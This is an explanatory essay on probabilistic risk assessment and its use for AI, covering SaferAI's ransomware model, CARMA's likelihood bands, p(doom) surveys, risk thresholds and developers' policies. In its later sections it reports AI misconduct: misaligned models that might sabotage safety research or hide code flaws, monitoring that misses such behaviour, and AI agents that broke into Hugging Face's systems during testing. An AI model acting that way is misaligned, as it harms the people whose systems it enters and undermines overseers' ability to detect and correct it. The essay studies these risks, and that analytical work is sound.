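Past attacks can mislead the defender too. In another invented example, 46% of type A attacks have succeeded, compared with 11% of type B. Elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks. Within each group, B was about twice as likely to succeed. A defender who saw only the overall rates might reasonably strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards B, the method that works better for them.

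The best reply for Ezell and colleagues is that the defender still has to divide a limited budget, which requires some view of what attackers will do. Brown and Cox use probabilities in their own example and accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn. Their argument is therefore against treating an attack as a random event, not against calculating risk. Once an attack has begun, an ordinary PRA can still help answer questions that don't depend on the attacker's choices, such as whether an alarm will work.

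When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which here means protecting against both plans. But if the attacker can't investigate after all, this choice doubles the expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

### Is it enough for PRA to inform the decision?

Apostolakis's general answer to critics is that PRA should inform decisions but never be the only basis for them. He argues that the uncertainties exist whether or not anyone calculates a risk, so decision-makers are better off with a peer-reviewed estimate than without one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues similarly that people have no alternative to rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

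Apostolakis thinks industries come to accept PRA in three phases. At first, safety specialists are sceptical. Then they begin to act on "negative" insights, which reveal failures they had overlooked. Finally they trust "positive" insights, which suggest that some safety requirements improve safety too little to justify their cost. He dated the start of the third phase in American nuclear regulation to 1998, about 25 years after the first reactor PRA began.

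His defence is much stronger for negative insights than for positive ones. If a PRA reveals a weak valve, replacing it will usually improve safety even if the analysts have missed other dangers. But when a PRA suggests that a safeguard adds little, that finding applies only to the accidents in the model, and the safeguard may also protect against an accident nobody has listed. An organisation should therefore demand more evidence before removing a safeguard than before adding one.

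This largely resolves the worry that the analysis may be wrong, as long as other protection remains. A reactor with a mistaken PRA still has its safety margins and containment building. The particle colliders had no such second layer. Their only safeguard was the decision whether to switch them on, which depended on the safety argument itself.

The traditional methods that Apostolakis would keep alongside PRA don't fully cover accidents in which every part works, because a spare component or a wider margin does not correct a misleading gauge. Engineers also need a method such as STPA that looks for unsafe interactions.

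Apostolakis relies on independent peer review to counter pressure from sponsors, and he says experienced analysts become more suspicious as reported probabilities get lower. Rae and colleagues object that telling a good PRA from a bad one is "itself a black art". Apostolakis also acknowledges that there was no formal method for combining PRA results with other safety requirements, so the outcome depended on the judgement of the people in charge. A manager under pressure could therefore give a favourable number too much weight while still describing the decision as risk-informed.

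His article does not discuss intelligent adversaries, and his general answer doesn't solve the problem they pose. In Brown and Cox's example, the simple PRA supports concentrating on B even when the attacker's research makes that the wrong choice. A defender who treats this result as one consideration among several will still lean towards B, unless someone asks what the attacker could find out.

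## Can the risk from an advanced AI system be calculated this way?

Analysts have begun to calculate some of the risks from general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that people can use for many tasks. They have got furthest with cybercrime, because police and security companies kept records of attacks and losses before criminals used AI. Nobody has comparable records for a disaster in which people lose control of an AI system. Even for cybercrime, analysts have had to use expert judgement in place of much of the evidence that an ordinary probabilistic risk assessment would use.

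### What PRA assumes

Engineers could find the failure rate of each pump in the cooling plant by counting failures. But an AI model is a very large network of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and researchers can't yet divide it into components with known jobs. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a power grid, which an analyst can draw as generators, transformers and breakers before combining their failure rates. A fault tree for an AI model's harmful behaviour has no such component failures to use as its basic events.

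PRA also assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system can fail. A pump only moves water, but one AI model may write a school essay, run payroll software and help a thief, so the list of initiating events has no natural end. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, whereas a broken pump is fairly easy to notice.

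A plant's past failures help predict its future ones because equipment such as pumps changes little from year to year. AI developers release new models often and can change an existing one by training it further, so a record of safe use may come from a model that has since been changed or replaced. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

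Finally, PRA usually treats the frequency of initiating events as fixed. This assumption fails when people cause harm deliberately and adapt to the defences, as terrorists do. An AI system under assessment may also help an attacker adapt, and one that pursued goals its developers did not intend might find its own way around their safeguards.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research organisation. Their method starts from "aspects" of an AI system, including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings let it do (such as run programs or send payments), and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider how harm could result if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it.

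Assessors then trace pathways from aspects to harm. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system edit its prescription records. An assessor working forward might find that a wrong edit changes a dose, a nurse gives that dose, and the same error reaches every hospital that uses the system. An assessor working backward from "many patients receive the wrong drug" might find a different route, in which a criminal tricks the system into making the edits. Engineers divide the work in the same way between event trees, which trace forward, and fault trees, which trace backward.

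Assessors place each pathway in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, because Wisakanto and colleagues think the evidence can't support anything more exact. Each band covers roughly a factor of ten. A separate paper on method, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes the result as a ten-level matrix, with severities from marginal to globally catastrophic, and quotes the formula that CARMA suggests for likelihood:

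P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor put these at 90%, 10% and 1%, the result would be 9 in 10,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. But if the last two inputs could each be three times too high or too low, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 1,000, and most of that range is in the next band up, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Reporting a band avoids false precision, but the true value may still fall outside it.

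A spreadsheet tool combines the results into a report card, and the assessors record their evidence and assumptions for each estimate. The method's main strength is that it makes assessors look beyond the dangers everyone already discusses, but this creates a lot of work. Murray and colleagues consider the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming", and prefer to study a few scenarios in much more detail.

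### From test scores to attack probabilities

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, applied their own method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They made these estimates first for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability.

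They connect the estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which an arrow from one to another shows that the second depends on the first. The AI's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is at the top. Arrows run from the score to the number of attackers, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and other quantities. When analysts enter a new score, the network recalculates everything below it.

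SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Estimators look at a task and judge how much an AI that could solve it and all the easier tasks would change each quantity.

Real AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so SaferAI's analysts had to approximate. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the analysts treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

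Some of the links between tests and crimes are also weak. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, for example, although several of the attacks depend on it. SaferAI used Cybench to help estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could lock the victim's files. The analysts acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this purpose.

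### Ransomware against smaller companies

One scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten experienced criminals, and the victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. SaferAI's baseline, without AI, is

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from nine stages that an attack must get through, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success. The $0.8 million is mostly recovery costs. It also includes an average ransom of $165,000, because SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing.

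The figure of ten groups is an estimate. SaferAI began with an estimate of 700 criminal teams worldwide that rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that about 200 of them had ten members. It then kept the 40% of these that might attack companies of this size, the 40% of those that both lock and steal files, and the 29% of those that break in by the method in the scenario. The analysts put the number of groups between 1 and 40. For attempts per group, three lines of reasoning gave 150, 350 and 400, and the analysts chose 200.

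The table compares the baseline with a scenario in which attackers have full use of AI. Each column's total is the product of SaferAI's most likely values for the inputs. SaferAI published the AI inputs and the baseline total, and the other totals are calculated from its inputs.

| | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every task on both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
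| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

By this calculation, the AI of October 2025 raises the yearly loss about two and a half times, mainly because more attempts succeed. But SaferAI's own totals for attackers with AI, which come from a Monte Carlo simulation, are quite different. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely yearly loss is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, it is $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

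Murray and colleagues measure the effect of AI by comparing the averages of simulated results with and without it. The closeness of the $102 million baseline to the simulated $103 million does not show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of the most likely inputs, which usually differs from the most likely total in a simulation. Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine most likely values across several factors, and they acknowledge that their baseline does so.

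The ranges are more informative than either total. For the AI of October 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, so the result could not show whether the risk was above or below a limit such as $500 million a year.

### People and language models as estimators

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers at a workshop and estimated again. The small-company scenario alone required 50 such judgements from each expert, so SaferAI used human experts only for that scenario.

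For all nine scenarios, it also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it instructed to answer as each of five imaginary experts. The AI inputs and simulated totals above come from those answers. On the small-company scenario, SaferAI could compare the two kinds of estimator:

- For the chance of success at each stage, the language model's answers were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away.
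- For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of groups, the language model's answers were often lower, by as much as 70%.
- For the total, the experts expected a much larger increase, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The experts did not agree closely either. A few very high estimates pulled their average total above the middle half of the simulated results. One expert seemed to ignore the baseline and gave a number a third of its size, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. The language model's answers were closer together, but sometimes implied that an AI able to solve harder tasks would do less damage.

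The similarity of the five imaginary experts' estimates is weak evidence that they were right, because one language model produced them all and they could share its errors. SaferAI found that a second round of estimates did not improve the model's answers, whereas discussion often improves those of human panels. The close match between the model's stage probabilities and those of human experts is more encouraging, but it shows only that the model can imitate these experts, who may themselves be wrong.

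In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading government and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025. The language model's explanations referred to AI tools misleading skilled attackers and slowing them down. Part of the fall was an artefact of the language model's ranges, which tended to be narrower and more even than the baseline's and so left out some of the extreme losses that raise an average.

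The result for espionage soon looked doubtful. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly hindered attackers, though one campaign can't show how much AI raised the overall risk of espionage.

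### Has anyone checked the results?

No one has yet tested SaferAI's estimates of the effect of AI against what happened afterwards. Murray and colleagues describe their general method as "validated through extensive application", but applying a method nine times does not test whether its answers are right. In the cybercrime study, they more cautiously advise against using the numbers directly for decisions.

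SaferAI did check the baseline against recorded ransom payments. The baseline implies that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone doing this work earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. This makes it less likely that the baseline is wildly wrong, but the check depends on SaferAI's guess that about 3,000 people do this work.

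Murray and colleagues also suggest testing models against future losses. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, analysts will know they have to revise it. Smaller effects would be hard to detect because losses vary so much anyway. In one survey they cite, the average ransom payment halved from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025. AI could have doubled the harm per attack while some other change cut it by three-quarters, and the average would still have halved.

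SaferAI's estimates assume that criminals can get round every safeguard on an AI model and that companies do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions make the calculated risk too high. The estimates also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and do not model rare, enormous losses separately, which may make the calculated risk too low.

The method would be harder still to apply to disasters with no precedent. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover loss of control over AI, but acknowledge a problem with attacks that don't happen today. If nobody attempts an attack without AI, multiplying the number of attackers by the effect of AI gives zero, so analysts must estimate the whole risk directly. Loss of control is an extreme case, since it can't happen without AI.

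For now, the calculation is most useful for finding out what experts disagree about. Two experts who differ about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" can check whether they disagree about the number of criminals, their success rate or the damage, and then look for evidence on that point.

### Using a network to set a threshold

In January 2026, Jackson and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a related use of Bayesian networks, to decide when the risk from an AI model has become intolerable. They objected that existing thresholds often rely only on tests of what a model can do. Their network would combine test results with evidence about attackers, defences and real incidents, and analysts would update it with new evidence. They illustrated the approach with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords.

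An invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose analysts give a new AI model a 20% chance of being a serious help to phishing gangs. If it is, they see a 30% chance that yearly losses will double. If it isn't, the chance is 2%. The overall chance of doubling is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

Now suppose testers try to run a realistic phishing campaign with the model and succeed. The analysts believe such a test would succeed 80% of the time with a seriously helpful model and 10% of the time with any other. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this model is seriously helpful rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance that losses will double rises to about 21%. If the developer had set a risk threshold of 10%, the model would now exceed it.

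The answer depends on how well the test distinguishes the two kinds of model. If the test would also succeed 60% of the time with a model that helped little, the same result would raise the chance of doubling only to 9%, and the model would stay under the threshold. Test results therefore don't remove the need for expert judgement, because someone still has to estimate how likely each result is with each kind of model.

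Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single threshold for phishing. A developer could use their approach to identify which evidence would change the decision, but choosing 10% rather than 1% would still be a judgement about how much harm to accept.

### Personal estimates of catastrophe

The best-known numbers about AI risk are personal estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, often called "p(doom)". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, has put the risk below 0.01%. Neither man published a calculation, so nobody can trace this thousandfold disagreement to a particular input.

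Asking more people doesn't solve that problem. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was 5% in a group asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% in another group asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a failure to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The higher second median suggests that many answers expressed general worry instead of a considered probability.

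A 2026 Delphi study also collected overall judgements from 272 experts, who could revise their answers after seeing each other's. Its panel was 30 times the size of SaferAI's, which reduces the influence of any one person. But SaferAI's nine experts estimated separate parts of a described attack, so an outsider can dispute one estimate and recalculate the total. This isn't possible with an overall judgement, whatever the size of the panel.

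Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such figures. They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no class of events is similar enough to use instead. The second is to calculate the risk from well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using physics, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they see no reason to trust for an event of this kind.

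Some forecasters have excellent records on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this skill may not carry over to very unlikely events, for which a track record is poor evidence of accuracy. Tournaments often score a forecast by the square of its error. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.0001 points, and someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance loses practically nothing. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk by a factor of 10,000 and still rank among the best.

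In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster with a strong record put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants debated for months and hardly changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's unexplained estimate is not such a reason.

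Defenders of these estimates reply, as defenders of PRA do, that doing nothing is also a choice. They can also argue that the disagreement matters less than it seems, because even 0.38% by 2100 is a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per year for every person alive. That is about 50 times the level British regulators regard as broadly acceptable for a member of the public, and the experts' figure is higher.

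This second reply works only if the lower figure is roughly right. If good forecasters exaggerate tiny risks, the true figure could be far below 0.38%, and no one could tell from their records. It could also be higher. Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend that governments adopt policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

Their argument is strong against using an extinction probability as a limit, or comparing it with the calculated risk of a reactor. It is weaker against estimates like SaferAI's, which start from recorded crimes and include the steps of the calculation. Some researchers have tried to bring estimates of catastrophic risk closer to that standard by asking conditional questions. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who asked how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise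 if AI enabled a given share of science students to make a dangerous virus. Researchers could one day test whether AI has that effect, but they would still have to judge how much the students' ability would raise the chance of an attack.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Analysts can also look for dangerous situations without estimating how likely they are. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies Leveson's method of examining unsafe commands and misleading feedback to the most advanced AI systems. Mylius started from a published safety case about an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) used inside the company that developed it. The danger was that the agent might send sensitive information out of the company.

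STPA has one important advantage for AI: it doesn't need components with failure rates. Suppose a monitoring program alerts staff when the agent does something suspicious, and staff can suspend the agent. An analyst would ask when suspending the agent, or failing to suspend it, could be unsafe. Staff might restore the agent's access before they know what caused an alert, or ignore a real alert because the monitor has raised so many false ones. In both cases, the agent, the monitor and the staff could be working as intended.

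Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and he suggested using it to check the coverage of existing safety measures. He also thought language models could do part of the analysis. But he examined a single scenario and only some of the unsafe commands in it, so he showed that STPA can be applied to AI, but not that it would prevent accidents. Analysts would also have to repeat the analysis whenever the company gave the agent new permissions.

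A company could pair STPA with a Bayesian network, as engineers can pair STPA with PRA. But the network's probabilities would depend on evidence that hardly exists, such as data on how often staff ignore a genuine alert from an AI monitor.

### What the modellers have not settled

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed these methods. Jackson and colleagues include people who developed the CARMA, SaferAI and Berkeley approaches, so they have reason to favour such modelling, which makes their criticisms of it more credible. They write that there is no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, and that current methods can't handle the number of variables or the ways they interact.

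Jackson and colleagues list open questions about how to build a risk model, how much it should cover, how to obtain and combine expert judgements, how to test the results, and who should be responsible for them. Several of these questions involve trade-offs. For example, SaferAI narrowed its scenarios to make its estimates more accurate, but a developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know its effect on all cybercrime. Covering more types of cybercrime would take many more scenarios, each requiring dozens of judgements from experts who are already scarce.

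More detailed networks have a similar drawback. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each judgement easier, but the number of probabilities grows quickly because each step may depend on several others. If a step depends on three earlier ones that can each succeed or fail, experts must give eight probabilities for it, and if it depends on six, they must give 64.

Jackson and colleagues want independent evaluators to test AI systems, and permanent institutions to keep the risk models up to date. Updating is particularly difficult because AI changes quickly. SaferAI published its estimates in December 2025, using benchmark results from that October. Researchers might test those estimates against crime records from 2026, but by then attackers will have newer AI.

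## Do AI developers and governments base decisions on risk numbers?

Estimates like SaferAI's have so far played little part in decisions about which AI models to train or release. The leading developers mostly test what a model can do, then judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Governments have begun to require risk assessments, but they let developers express the results in words.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe AI risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, or in other ways, and they have mostly used capabilities.

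### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood of a given harm. An example might be that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 1 in 1,000. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. For the same danger, it might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

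*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why thresholds based on a model's capabilities are easier to use than thresholds based on risk. A company can test what its model is able to do. To estimate the risk, it also needs to know how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well their targets can defend themselves. Governments hold much of that information, while companies know most about the models. Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only to identify models that need a closer look.

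The risk from an AI model depends on more than its capabilities. Suppose ten criminal groups each try once a year to shut down a power network, and each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a shutdown is then about 1 in 1,000. A regulator decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to that chance, so a model reaches the limit when it doubles each group's chance of success. Analysts judge that a model would do this if it could find a way into the network's control computers without expert help. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the model's developer tests for it. If 30 groups were trying instead of ten, the same model would add about 3 in 1,000. The developer's test would give the same result, although the added risk would be three times the limit.

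In outline, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how the harm could happen to set capability thresholds at the abilities that would push risk above that level. The company would then rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to release an AI model.

They don't want the risk estimate alone to determine either step, because such estimates are still unreliable. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. It could also compare the estimated risk of a release directly with the risk threshold, as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but this wouldn't automatically block the release.

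### How small increases add up

Developers often assess a model's *marginal risk*, the difference it makes compared with some baseline, instead of the total risk. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI. Criminals were already attacking companies, so the developer of a new model can be responsible only for the increase. Choosing the baseline is difficult, however. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models.

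If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can keep rising even though every model passes. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and a new model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. Over a year, several companies release a total of 12 models, each adding 0.09 points. All 12 pass, and the yearly chance of an attack more than doubles, to about 2.1%. If the companies had instead compared the risk with its level before the first release, and allowed a total increase of 0.5 points, the sixth model would have failed.

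A company may also want to count the models it expects its competitors to release, since holding back its own seems to achieve little if rivals will soon offer the same ability. Koessler and colleagues point out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

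### Anthropic's policy and its verbal ratings

Anthropic has changed its position on this problem. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but if every leading developer relied on it, none would pause.

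The policy avoids the moving baseline in one case. To decide whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so that small improvements since then add up.

Some of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy contain numbers, but these describe ability and speed, not harm. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For harm, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not specify how large an increase would be significant.

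Anthropic also publishes its overall judgements of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for this kind of danger, which it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

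Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk", but it does not appear to attach a probability to "low" or "very low". The August report still comes close to a PRA. It identifies eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in computer code. It divides the expected harm into parts and breaks each part into factors, including how likely a kind of misalignment is and how likely the safeguards are to miss it. It rates these factors with terms such as "low" and "somewhat low", whereas a PRA would assign them probabilities.

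Nobody can multiply those ratings. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the combined probability of two "low" factors could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 400. Anthropic's analysts may well have a narrower range in mind, but readers can't tell what it is.

The supporting evidence includes tests of the models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave, and records of how the models behave in use. Much of the argument relies on Anthropic not having seen severe misbehaviour, which is good evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed it. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly doing something dangerous, and then find no sign of it. Their estimate should fall to about 1% if their monitoring catches such behaviour 9 times in 10, but only to about 5% if it catches it half the time.

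Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt Anthropic's monitoring. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, an incident during its model testing in April had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These failures to notice what models did during tests weaken an argument based on not having seen deliberate sabotage, though they don't show that Anthropic would miss it.

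The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also downgraded the rating it had given itself in February, because filters it believed were working had been off for contractors' exchanges for eleven months. A numerical estimate made in February would have been wrong too, but if it had included a probability that the filters fail, outsiders could have changed that figure and recalculated the total. With a verbal rating, they have to rely on Anthropic to say how much the missing filters mattered.

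Outside reviewers can still challenge a verbal rating. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examined this argument and also saw unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the argument. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August Anthropic rated the risk "low" and was less sure of it, because its models had begun to reach the top of its best tests. The blogger described the rating as unchanged, although METR had described the February conclusion as "very low". An update in between may explain the difference, but the two accounts don't show whether the estimated risk had risen.

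Anthropic has disclosed more in these reports than it had to. Another blogger, thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of them at first but changed his mind because they contained so much new and sometimes alarming information. But the reports have not tied a rating to a decision. Axios reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping Model 2 private would not remove the danger rated "low", because much of that danger comes from models working inside the company.

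### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The 2025 version defines the severe harm it is meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it doesn't specify a probability of such harm that OpenAI would accept. A High rating therefore describes what a model can do, and a model with that rating could pose little risk if its safeguards worked well. The difference between capability and risk was harder to see in the 2023 version, which, as Koessler and colleagues point out, called the capability levels "risk thresholds".

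The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its "critical capability levels" by the additional expected harm that a model could cause. Expected harm takes probability into account, so this is in principle a risk threshold, but the company gives no figure for it. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company relies on a safety case, like those Britain requires for offshore oil platforms.

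None of the three companies has clearly calculated a probability of harm, at least in public, and that is only the first of the five positions on risk numbers. Anthropic comes closest, because it sets out the structure of a calculation and publishes the result in words instead of a number. All three set limits in advance, as NASA and the NRC do, but the companies' limits apply to a model's abilities instead of its risk. Test results also don't settle everything by themselves. For example, Anthropic says its reports will explain whether it believes the benefits of training or releasing a model justify the risks.

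The companies also differ in how they respond when a model crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues found that some treat it as a reason not to release the model or to stop developing it, while others add specified safeguards and continue. They also found that developers often leave out a safety margin for test errors or later improvements in the model. Engineers have good reason to want such a margin for a new rocket, and AI models may be much less familiar than rockets.

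### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Developers who sign the Code must model how each risk could lead to harm (Measure 3.3) and estimate how probable and severe that harm is (Measure 3.4).

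However, the Code leaves much open. It calls for "state of the art" modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer may express the risk estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". The Code requires developers to decide in advance what risk they will accept and to include a safety margin. But they must define their risk levels by what a model can do, and adding a risk estimate is optional.

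California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to disclose how they will prevent severe harms and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law sets a maximum probability of harm. As the table shows, lawmakers and companies have been more willing to quantify the size of a disaster than its likelihood.

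| Document | Size of the harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
| Anthropic's policy, for new chemical or biological weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | "Significantly more likely" |
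| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own estimate | The developer's own estimate, in numbers or words |

Britain's limit for industrial sites, by contrast, specifies both a death toll of 50 and a frequency of once in 5,000 years. California sets no such frequency, so AI developers there know which disasters to consider but not how unlikely they must make them.

The laws resemble the companies' policies partly because lawmakers started from those policies. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. Lawmakers therefore had working examples of capability thresholds to draw on, but no comparable examples of risk thresholds for AI.

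### The response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped more of its work on its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

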